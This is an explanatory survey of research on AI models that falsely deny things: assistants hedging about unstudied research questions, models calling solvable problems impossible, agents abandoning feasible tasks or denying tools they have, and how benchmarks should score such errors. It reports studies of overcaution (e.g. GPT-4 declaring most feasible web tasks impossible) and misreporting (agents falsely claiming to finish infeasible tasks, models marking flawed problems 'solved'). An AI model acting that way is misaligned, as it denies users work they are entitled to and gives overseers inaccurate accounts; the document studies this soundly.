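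By November 2025, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others had begun to post failed AI searches on the site. Bubeck and colleagues call such a record a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. It is much weaker than a proof, but it shows who or what has searched, which the label "open" alone does not. The list also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

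Even a strong model's search can miss things, and a model that cites no earlier work may not have looked for any. Bubeck and colleagues describe two researchers who asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes. It eventually gave an elegant proof of one half of the answer, a result they believed was new. They learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro directly what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper.

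A failed calculation can mislead a model in the same way as a failed search. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, meaning transformations that turn one solution of the equation into another. After five minutes, the model replied that there were none beyond trivial ones, although Lupsasca had already found three. In a new session, Lupsasca first gave the model a simpler version of the equation without the black hole. The model solved that, then found the right answer to the original question.

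### Open questions that sound already studied

The label "open" made solved problems look unsolved, but assistants can also make the opposite mistake. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found that when assistants were asked whether anyone had studied a research question, they often didn't say plainly that nobody had, even when they judged that to be the case.

Zyskind took 40 questions from papers accepted for a 2026 conference on language models. The papers came out after the models were trained, and reviewers had accepted the work as new. Zyskind asked each assistant in ordinary words whether anyone had already studied the question. The assistant could search for earlier research, but the search excluded the paper that answered the question. In a separate session, the same model received the papers it had found and had to answer yes or no.

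| System | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |

The ordinary answers rarely stated outright that someone had already studied the question. Most described it as open but said earlier papers had done most of the research needed to answer it. When asked whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share, GPT-6 Sol replied, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The main paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. In the separate session, Sol answered that the question had not been studied.

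All 40 questions were open, so a model that always answered "unstudied" would have scored 100% in the left-hand column. Zyskind therefore also tested the six systems on a mixture of studied and open questions, and their yes-or-no judgments about whether each question had been studied were between 89% and 99% accurate.

The six systems were also much clearer about questions that someone had already studied. When Zyskind supplied the paper that answered a question, they plainly reported the earlier study in 88% to 100% of their ordinary answers. So their vagueness mainly affects the negative claim that nobody has studied a question.

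Some caution about that claim is reasonable, because no search covers all research. An assistant could say that it had found no such study but might have missed one. The assistants in Zyskind's test mostly gave a worse reason for doubt. They claimed that earlier papers contained work that wasn't in them. Three of the assistants made 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering one of the 40 questions, and an independent check found 34 of those claims wrong. When the assistants checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

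Models hedged much more often when they were given the closest earlier paper. Zyskind took questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two important parts, such as the method or the setting, so that searches found no paper answering the new version. The models then received four related papers, including the one that answered the original question. When Zyskind replaced that paper with another on the same topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33% across the six systems, and from 70% to 18% for Astra. The models' yes-or-no judgments changed much less. They called the questions open in 97% of cases with the close paper and 91% without it.

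Claude models showed a smaller effect, possibly because they remembered most of the papers that Zyskind had removed. Across all six systems, removing a paper reduced hedging by 47 points if the model didn't remember it, but by only 14 if it did.

More capable models tended to have a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers. Across 22 models that read the same papers, the rank correlation between capability and gap size was 0.81. This is partly because some older models wrongly judged that open questions had been studied, so they had no correct judgment for their ordinary answers to obscure. Among the 16 current models, the correlation was lower, at 0.59, with wide uncertainty.

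In Zyskind's method, the model separately judges whether anyone has studied the question and how much of it each cited paper covers. A fixed template then turns these judgments into an answer that gives the decision, describes what the closest paper leaves unanswered and lists the other papers as related work. With this method, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8% to 95%. When all six systems used the same papers, the average share rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to state their judgment first raised the average only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered.

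It is less clear how much this would help researchers. Zyskind used AI models as stand-ins for readers and asked whether they would pursue each project. After a hedged answer, meaning one that didn't plainly call the question open, the models recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work 84% of the time, compared with 23% after an answer that did. They almost never recommended dropping a project, even after a hedged answer. With the repaired answers, one pair of models recommended explaining the difference about as often as before, and another pair did so much less often.

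The repair also makes answers worse on questions that someone has already studied. In a test with 30 such questions, Astra's ordinary answers always included a paper that answered the question, but the repaired answers included one only 93% of the time. If the model wrongly judges that nobody has studied a question, the template puts that false claim in the first sentence.

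## How often do models call solvable problems or feasible tasks impossible?

Most research on impossible problems measures how often a model offers a solution when there isn't one, which is the opposite of a false denial. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed a phrase in simple puzzles so that the familiar method no longer worked. Thirty-two of the altered text puzzles had no solution, such as which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. No model scored above 15% on these puzzles. OpenAI's o1 scored 14% and DeepSeek-R1 3%.

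Yan and colleagues then told the models to follow the literal wording and assured them that the puzzles contained no mistakes. With that instruction and one example of an unsolvable puzzle, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58%, though DeepSeek-R1's rose only to 11%. But the instruction made several models worse at the original, solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on them fell from 82% to 44%. When a puzzle asked whether a game was fair, for example, models questioned the definition of "fair" and gave no definite answer.

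Those models date from early 2025 or before. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), OpenAI's later model o3 still gave ordinary solutions to 29% of nonsensical school problems. By October 2026, some models did better on a harder test. Of the 14 that Yang and Wang tried on their 30 pairs of mechanics problems, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible versions, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only three. Results also varied between runs. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs, but only 12 when Yang and Wang repeated the test about a day later.

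False claims that a problem is unsolvable get much less attention. Researchers have trained models to detect unsolvable problems, as in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), but ordinary benchmarks of solvable problems score "this is impossible" like any other wrong answer. Only a few studies count such answers separately.

### Solvable problems that models called unsolvable

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1 from 2024, writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on 600 solvable problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers also made 100 unsolvable problems by adding a condition that contradicted the rest of the goal. Earlier models had almost never called block problems like these impossible, whether or not they were.

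With ordinary wording, o1-preview recognised 27% of the unsolvable problems and never called a solvable one impossible. Valmeekam and colleagues then replaced the words with random strings, which left the logic unchanged. With this wording, the model recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and called 69 of the 600 solvable ones (11.5%) impossible.

A verdict of "impossible" on a disguised problem was therefore weak evidence that it was unsolvable. If half of the problems had been unsolvable, about 42% of these verdicts would have been wrong. A conventional planning program solved all 600 solvable problems in about a quarter of a second each.

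The disguise also made the problems much harder for o1-preview, which solved 98% of the solvable problems with ordinary wording and 37% with random strings. The false verdicts therefore appeared where the model often failed to find a solution, which suggests that it sometimes called a problem impossible because it had failed to solve it.

Most of the models Yang and Wang tested rarely rejected a valid problem, but gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rejected 14 of the 30 valid problems and only 10 of the 30 impossible ones. Each time, the only reason it gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. It also failed all 25 problems in a separate set of the same kind. The model may therefore have been unable to solve the valid problems it rejected, even though they were solvable. A user who sees only "cannot solve" can't tell whether the problem is impossible or just too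 hard for the model.

### What happens when a prompt mentions unsolvable problems

Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tested whether a warning makes models call solvable problems unsolvable. They translated 313 solvable and 1,102 unsolvable mathematics problems into French and Greek. One unsolvable problem gives a town 1,000 residents and then refers to "each of the 900 residents". Six models received the problems twice, once with a plain request for a solution and once with a warning to check whether the problem was solvable and to answer "unsolvable" if it wasn't.

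With the plain request, only two models, both Qwen, recognised a substantial share of the unsolvable problems, about 25%. The warning made all six models answer "unsolvable" much more often, but some of the extra verdicts were wrong. This was clearest in two Llama models, one adapted to French and the other to Greek. In its own language, each rejected many more unsolvable problems but also many more solvable ones. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues suggest that the adaptation lowered the threshold for answering "unsolvable" in that language.

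The Gemma and Qwen models, whose original training covered many languages, recognised unsolvable problems about equally often in English, French and Greek. After the warning, however, they wrongly rejected solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. An instruction tested only in English could therefore cause more false denials for users of other languages.

A model might contain information about a flaw in a problem and still not mention it in its answer. To test this, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained a probe, similar to the one that detected outdated facts, to predict from a model's hidden states whether a problem was solvable. Another language model judged whether each reply treated the problem as solvable, and the researchers measured how often the probe's prediction matched that judgment.

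On unsolvable problems in English, agreement rose from 27% with the plain request to 76% with the warning for Gemma 4 31B, and from 51% to 80% for Qwen3 30B. This suggests that with the plain request, Gemma's hidden states often contained signs of a flaw that its answers did not reflect. Yang and Wang found a similar mismatch within the text of replies. The three recent models they tested failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 replies, and in 11 of those the model described the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original "solved".

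The probe results are weaker evidence about false claims of unsolvability. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained the probe on the correct labels, so it shows that the hidden states contain information about solvability but does not show that the model uses it to choose its answer. Also, a model that answered "unsolvable" more often would agree with the probe more often on unsolvable problems, even if it had become no better at recognising them. Agreement on solvable problems would help to rule this out, but the study reports it only as part of a combined figure.

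A model that solves fewer valid problems isn't always calling more of them unsolvable. In Yang and Wang's retest with the "flawed" label, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 30 valid problems, down from 24, but called only two of them flawed, up from none. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 29 solved to 25 without calling any valid problem flawed. Most of the loss therefore came from other mistakes.

### Feasible tasks that agents gave up on

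*WebArena* (2023), an early test of web agents, found a much higher rate of false denials. It set 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum. A few were impossible, such as finding the phone number of a shop whose site doesn't give one. When the instructions included a hint to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible.

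Without the hint, GPT-4's success rate on feasible tasks rose from 8.6% to 13.0%, while its success rate on impossible ones fell from 78% to 44%. Its overall score still improved because few of the tasks were impossible (about 36 of 812, judging from the percentages). The small gain on feasible tasks suggests that GPT-4 would have failed most of the feasible tasks it gave up on, though graduate students completed 77% of the feasible tasks they tried.

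More recent studies have mostly found false continuation. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 infeasible tasks by removing a necessary tool from feasible ones. They counted a tool as necessary if it appeared in every successful attempt at the original task by three strong models. They instructed each agent to check whether it had the tools it needed and to reply "STOP" if it didn't.

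Across nine models, the rate of false continuation ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5 9B. Models that carried on and failed processed two to five times as much text as when they stopped early. Extended reasoning reduced false continuation by about 15 percentage points in two Qwen models but increased it by about 5 points in the largest Qwen model.

Some of the "infeasible" tasks were still possible. The method assumes that if every successful attempt used a tool, the task cannot be done without it. Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and could not confirm that 15 (5%) were infeasible. In one kind of case, the agent had lost its dictionary but still had a wiki and a search engine. Carrying on would have been right, but the benchmark would have counted it as an error.

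The instructions also forbade agents from using their own knowledge in place of a missing tool. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which a model had correctly answered a supposedly infeasible task, and in 91 it had called none of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. An agent can't make a payment from memory, but if a user wants a fact, a correct answer is more useful than "STOP". Whether a task counts as feasible can therefore depend on the rules as well as the agent's abilities.

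### Does better stopping mean more wrong stops?

Cheng and colleagues also split the work between two models, a planner that works out what the task requires and an executor that uses the tools. They report that this reduced average false continuation from 54.6% to 17.5%. These figures match the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as executor with GPT-5.5 as planner, each averaged over four sets of tasks. They don't cover all nine models, whose average was 49.4%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from using GPT-5.5, which had a rate of only 23.5% on its own.

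A fairer comparison keeps the same model deciding whether to stop. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as planner and GPT-5.5 as executor, the rate was 7.3%. The rate for Qwen3.5 122B fell from 57.8% when it worked alone to between 2.6% and 4.1% when it was the planner. Changing the executor made little difference, so planning before acting probably does help agents notice missing tools.

Cheng and colleagues ran these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so it is unclear whether the planners also stopped more feasible ones. An appendix gives a combined score for both kinds of task, but for feasible tasks it uses the success rate of the executor working alone. A planner that stopped every task would therefore score about 75% if paired with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, higher than the 68% scored by the best real pairs. The researchers did measure how often models working alone succeeded on feasible tasks, but they did not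 separate wrong stops from other failures.

Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, give some evidence that agents can get better at stopping when an instruction is infeasible, with little downside. They tested ten agents that operate apps from screenshots. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as clicking the delete button to save a file, and others didn't fit what was on the screen. The agents chose the right action for more than 70% of feasible instructions on average but stopped for fewer than 10% of infeasible ones.

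When prompted to check feasibility before acting, GPT-5 correctly stopped on 51% of self-contradictory instructions, up from 4% without the prompt, while its success rate on feasible instructions stayed at 76%. With the same prompt, OS-Atlas, a smaller agent, correctly stopped on only 7% of self-contradictory instructions, up from 4%, and its success rate on feasible ones fell from 60% to 54%.

*CURA* (2026) directly reports how often its computer-use agent wrongly stops feasible tasks. The agent runs a feasibility check before starting each task. The check stopped 20 of 27 infeasible tasks and none of the 333 feasible ones, so the true rate of wrong stops could still be as high as about 1%. If the check runs out of steps before reaching a verdict, as it did on 14 tasks, the agent treats the task as feasible. This avoids wrongly stopping feasible tasks but can let infeasible ones through.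 The agent falsely claimed to have finished all seven infeasible tasks that the check missed. These cost about 37 cents each on average, compared with less than one cent for a correct stop.

### Two missing programs

An agent can gather accurate evidence and still wrongly conclude that a task is impossible. For *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), Huawei's openJiuwen team ran an agent based on Claude Opus 5 on desktop tasks. One task was to convert a RAW file (unprocessed data from a camera's sensor) to JPEG using only the image editor GIMP.

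The team had switched off a preliminary step in which the agent inspects the computer and loads advice about its software. GIMP displayed a message that it had no RAW loader. The agent then confirmed that darktable and RawTherapee, two programs for handling RAW files, were also missing, and declared the task infeasible. But earlier runs had completed the task, so it could be done without either program.

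The full system completed this task, but the team ran each version only once on these tasks, so chance could explain the difference. The preliminary step must list findings and a reason before it can end a task as infeasible. The software checks that these are present but not that they are correct, so the step can still end a feasible task by mistake.

This was the only one of 36 feasible tasks that the agent declared infeasible without the preliminary step, and it correctly identified all 14 infeasible ones. The table compares the agent with other systems for which researchers counted both kinds of verdict. The last column is a calculation of how many "impossible" verdicts would be wrong if one task in ten were really impossible.

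| System | Possible tasks called impossible | Impossible tasks recognised | Share of "impossible" verdicts that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the hint to stop, *WebArena* | 55% | 78% | 86% |
| o1-preview on disguised block problems, Valmeekam and colleagues | 11.5% | 16% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b on mechanics problems, Yang and Wang | 47% | 33% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 on mechanics problems, retest by Yang and Wang | 3% | 90% | 25% |
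| openJiuwen agent without the preliminary step, *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* | 3% | 100% | 20% |
| Feasibility check in *CURA* | 0% | 74% | 0% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, and the 3% figures for Sonnet 5.5 and the openJiuwen agent each come from a single wrong verdict. But even a low rate matters when most tasks are possible. As the calculation shows, a model that wrongly rejects one possible task in 30 can still be wrong in a quarter of the cases where it says "impossible".

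### Claims about the model's own abilities

An assistant can also deny an ability it has, for example by saying "I can't open files" when it has a tool for opening them. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes replies in which ChatGPT told students it could not run code or browse the web. Students who received messages about such limits were less likely to return to ChatGPT, but the study counts these messages together with policy refusals and replies to requests that lacked necessary information.

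Whether a model is wrong to say it can't do something depends on the product. The same model may have a code tool in one app and none in another, so it can't learn an answer from its training data that is always correct. A model that learned to say "I can't browse the web" from conversations with older assistants may also repeat it after its developer has added a search tool.

Studies of how models judge their own abilities mostly find overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its overall success rate. Models could still make false claims of inability, because a model that overestimates its success rate on average can give a low estimate for a task it can do.

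In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. The model gained a dollar for each contract it accepted and fulfilled, and lost a dollar for each one it accepted but failed to fulfil. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could fulfil about half of them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted as it gained experience, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half, and its profit rose.

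However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. A model can earn more by becoming cautious and still turn down a lot of work it could do. For example, a model that could fulfil 50 of 100 contracts might accept 50 and succeed on 30. It would then have turned down 20 of the 50 it could fulfil, or 40%.

Barkan and colleagues found that all the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked on longer programming tasks. This fits the evidence of false continuation in agents. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may behave differently.

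Models' judgments of their own abilities can also be unstable. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) found that models changed their judgment of whether they could do a task in more than 45% of cases after the task was slightly changed, and interpreted this as overconfidence. But if the change did not affect whether the model could do the task, one of its two judgments must have been wrong, and some of these errors may have been false claims of inability.

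None of these studies measures how often an assistant denies having a tool it has. One could count these denials in the feasible tasks that Cheng and colleagues used. The agents had every tool they needed for those tasks, so any "STOP" reply that blamed a missing tool would be a false denial.

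## How can an evaluation measure false denials?

Suppose a test asks 100 questions about whether something exists or can be done, and the right answer to 80 of them is "no". An assistant that always says "no" scores 80%, even though it makes a false denial on each of the other 20. A more careful assistant answers 19 of those 20 correctly but wrongly says "yes" to 20 of the other 80. It scores 79%, so a ranking by accuracy puts it below the assistant that always says "no".

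Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. Let s be the share of questions whose right answer is "no", a the rate of wrong "yes" answers to those questions, and d the rate of false denials on the rest. For an assistant that never abstains:

accuracy = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − d)

The assistant that always denies has a = 0 and d = 1, and the careful one has a = 0.25 and d = 0.05. If s falls from 0.8 to 0.2, their scores become 20% and 91%, though neither has changed its behaviour. A test should therefore report a and d separately.

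Separate rates can still mislead if the wording of a question hints at the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined yes-or-no questions that other researchers generated from news reports. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of one set right. News reports mostly cover things that happened. One question in the set asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Hardly anyone would ask that without having read a report of something similar, so the wording is a clue to the answer.

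The remedy is to use matched pairs of items that differ only in the fact that decides the answer. For example, the answer to "Can a compass and an unmarked straightedge divide every angle into three equal parts?" is "no", but it becomes "yes" if the straightedge has two marks on it. An assistant gets credit only if it answers both items correctly, so one that always gives the same answer scores zero. CROWN-QA uses such pairs, and the deciding fact is whether the evidence is complete.

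### A small specimen test

A test of false denials needs at least four types of question. Three of the examples below are the same question about multiplying two very large n-by-n tables, with a different exponent in each.

| Type | Example | Right answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Still impossible | Can anyone do it in about n^2.2 operations? | No, because OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent can't go below 2.25 |
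| Impossible until recently | Can anyone do it in about n^2.3 operations? | Yes, since October 2026 |
| Always possible | Can anyone do it in about n^3 operations? | Yes, by the school method |
| Undetermined | Does every 3-SAT formula without a solution have a short proof of that fact? | Nobody knows |

In a hypothetical test, three assistants answer 25 questions of each type. One always denies, one always abstains, and one checks before answering but makes some mistakes. Abstaining counts as the right answer to an undetermined question.

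| Result | Always denies | Always abstains | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to something that recently became possible (of 25) | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| "No" to something always possible (of 25) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" to something still impossible (of 25) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Yes" or "no" to an undetermined question (of 25) | 25 | 0 | 6 |
| Abstains although the answer is known (of 75) | 0 | 75 | 4 |
| Right answers (of 100) | 25 | 25 | 86 |

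The assistant that always denies and the one that always abstains both score 25%, although the first makes 50 false denials and the second makes none. A low rate of false denials isn't enough either, because the assistant that always abstains achieves it without giving any useful answers.

The types also help to find the cause of an error. All three false denials by the checking assistant concern things that recently changed, which suggests that its information was outdated. If an assistant denied old and new possibilities equally often, the cause would more likely be a general habit of saying "no".

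A real test would need many more questions. Three errors in 25 questions is a rate of 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. With 400 questions of that type, the margin of error would shrink to about three percentage points either way.

### Scoring by confidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary tests reward guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this right-or-wrong grading.

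They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t, so a model that wants the best score should answer only when it is more than t confident. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 in one place, but its own formula gives 3.)

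The rule applies to "no" as it does to any other answer. Suppose there is an even chance that something exists, and a search that would find it 80% of the time if it did comes back empty. "No" is then right about 83% of the time, and its expected score is 0.83 − 0.17 × 3, or about 0.33, so the assistant should say it. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, "no" is right 59% of the time and its expected score is about −0.65, so the assistant should abstain.

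The threshold also limits how long an assistant should repeat a "not yet" claim without checking. If the event has a constant hazard rate of h per year, a claim that was true at the training cutoff stays more than 75% likely to be true for about 0.29/h years. That is nearly three years if h = 0.1 and about seven months if h = 0.5.

In the specimen test, with a penalty of 3, the assistant that always denies scores −200 points, the abstainer 25 and the checking assistant 56. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and the checking assistant's score falls to −4, below the abstainer's. Whether its ten mistakes outweigh its usefulness depends on how much harm a mistake does.

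A single score still doesn't show which mistakes an assistant makes, because a false "yes" and a false "no" receive the same penalty. Testers who use the penalty also need to publish a separate rate for each error.

### Do models follow the stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025 in an updated version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in 2026. As the threshold rose, the models abstained on more of the 4,326 factual questions. But at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

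The experiment supported the argument about incentives. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the same change raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Other researchers have found models that barely respond to penalties for wrong answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions and never abstained. They responded somewhat more on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o abstained on 5% with no penalty and 21% when a wrong answer lost 100 points. With that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made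 almost no difference.

A model can also abstain often without responding to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With the instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the instruction, raising the threshold slightly lowered the rate.

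Moon suggests checking individual questions as well as the average. A model that declines a question at a stated threshold of t = 0.5 shouldn't answer it at t = 0.9, unless seeing the threshold changed its beliefs. One model made such inconsistent choices on 40% of the questions. The models had 3 to 8 billion weights, and Moon's extra tests went only up to 32 billion, so frontier models may follow thresholds better.

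Users also rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) avoids this problem. It tests products that answer from a collection of documents and takes off 4 points for a wrong answer, without telling the products about the penalty. This measures how a product behaves when a customer just asks a question. It seems the better main test for false denials, and a separate test with stated thresholds can measure whether a model can adjust to them.

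### When the answer key is out of date

Any "not yet" in an answer key can become outdated. Suppose a test asks whether 100 things are possible, the key says "no" to all of them, and 20 have since become possible. A model that repeats the old answers scores 100%, while one that knows about all the changes scores 80%. The test then rewards false denials and marks correct answers as fabrications.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated answers in five popular benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. One benchmark, from May 2023, still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. For questions whose answers can change over time, 24% to 64% of the benchmark answers disagreed with what an automated search found in July 2025. Models gave up-to-date answers that were marked wrong on 8% to 24% of these questions, depending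 on the model and benchmark.

The 64% is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019. It seems very high, because a yes-or-no answer can change only by reversing, and some of the disagreement may come from the search. Jiang and colleagues had people check whether the search's answers matched the pages it found. About 90% did, but the pages themselves could have been wrong or about something slightly different.

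FreshQA was an early attempt to keep an answer key current. *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced it with 600 questions, some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises, and a promise to update the answers regularly. *OKBench* (2025) compares FreshQA, which depends on people to revise the answers, with RealTime QA, which takes about 30 new questions a week from news quizzes, and StreamingQA, which covers 14 years of news but no longer gets updates.

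Researchers still use FreshQA, often together with harder tests. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, combined questions from FreshQA and two later benchmarks. On the FreshQA questions, GPT-5.4 scored 69% without search and 86% with it. On SealQA, which experts made harder until leading models consistently failed, the best score with search was 56%. Hu and colleagues checked the failures of two leading models by hand and found that some came from mistakes in the benchmark. Changes in the world had caused 86% of those mistakes, mostly by changing the right answer.

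A newer benchmark, *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), is due for yearly updates that remove any question most of the strongest models can answer without the web. This suits a test of search, but a test of false denials needs some of those questions as controls. Without them, evaluators couldn't distinguish an assistant with outdated knowledge from one that denies everything. A year is also a long time for "not yet" answers to remain correct. At a hazard of 0.5 per year, about 39% of them would become outdated between updates.

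Answer keys for things that don't exist have the same weakness. The list of nonexistent concepts in *PhantomBench* is based on a web collection that ends in 2023, so a term coined in 2024 could count as made up.

Putting a date in the question prevents the answer key from expiring. The answer to "Had anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 November 2026?" will always be "no", and the answer to the same question about 1 December will always be "yes". The two questions also make a good matched pair. But users mostly ask about the present, so a test needs undated questions as well. Testers can record when they last confirmed each answer, check it again before every run, and save the models' replies with their dates so that they can regrade the replies if a key had expired.

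### How AbstentionBench labels unsolved problems

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they should. Its "answer unknown" questions include unsolved problems. Models should abstain on these, so each one matches the undetermined type in the specimen test for as long as it stays unsolved.

If such a problem is solved, its label becomes wrong. A question about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true would have belonged in this group until November 2026. Under the old label, a model that reported the proof would now fail for not abstaining, while a model that said nobody had found a proof would pass despite making a false denial.

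The benchmark also includes FreshQA questions but labels them differently. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two versions of FreshQA, one from 28 October 2024, before the latest training cutoff among the models they tested, and one from 18 December 2024, after it. If an answer changed between versions, they labeled the question "should abstain". This label is reasonable for a model that can't search, but an assistant that looked up the new answer and gave it would be marked wrong.

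The benchmark also counts correcting a false premise as abstention. For example, a model abstains if it replies that leopards don't have wings when asked how fast winged leopards fly. A reply like "That didn't happen" could therefore count as abstention even when the event did happen, so a good abstention score on this benchmark doesn't show that a model avoids false denials.

### Judges with outdated knowledge

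Many tests use a language model to grade the replies, and its grades may still be wrong after the answer key is corrected. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judge models often fail to follow the answer key when it conflicts with what they learned in training. A judge trained before October 2026 might reject a correct reply about matrix multiplication even if the key contains the new answer. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on older models' replies struggle to grade those of newer, stronger models. Retraining them on newer replies helped a lot.

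A test of what users see has to grade ordinary answers. Testers could make models choose "yes", "no" or "can't tell", which a simple program can grade without judges, but Moon's experiment shows how much a required format can change a model's behaviour. Zyskind's assistants also gave clear yes-or-no judgments that their ordinary answers obscured.

Moon compared ways of doing this on 240 ordinary replies. A language-model judge agreed with the human labels on 97%, and a program that looked for matching words and phrases agreed on 84%. The program missed many abstentions that came after a reply's first sentence. So a judge may be the better choice, if testers first check it on questions whose answers changed after its training. They could give it a correct new answer and an outdated one, and see which it accepts.

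### Splitting questions at the training cutoff

An evaluation can look for outdated claims by comparing a model's errors on facts from before and after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may know some facts from after that date, because developers publish cutoffs only to tell users when answers may become unreliable.

One example involves a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked for the date of Joe Biden's 2023 meeting with Xi Jinping, which took place on 15 November, the model replied that there was "no public record of a specific meeting". When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date and place. It may have guessed, since news reports in October had discussed a possible visit. If it did know, its first reply was a false denial caused by what it had learned about its own cutoff, and a test would have wrongly counted that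 reply as missing knowledge.

Stated cutoffs can also be too late. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that the developer's cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B was ten quarters later than the date when the model's measured knowledge ended, though such estimates become unstable when a model's accuracy is close to guessing. A test based on the stated cutoff would count two and a half years of poorly learned facts as known. Asking a model whether it knows a fact isn't a good substitute, because GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o answered correctly substantially more often than they claimed to know the answer.

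Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the latest possible cutoff, since developers rarely change the weights after that, though they do change system prompts, which can contain newer facts. Testers could then separately analyse questions about changes well before the earliest measured drop in the model's knowledge, changes after its release, and changes in between. They would need to date each question by when the fact changed, because a recent article may be about an old fact, as *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* found with newly published claims.

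### Existing benchmarks

No public benchmark appears to test directly whether models repeat negative claims that are no longer true, though one may exist under another description. CROWN-QA instead tests whether supplied evidence justifies a "no", and Cheng and colleagues' tasks test whether agents notice missing tools.

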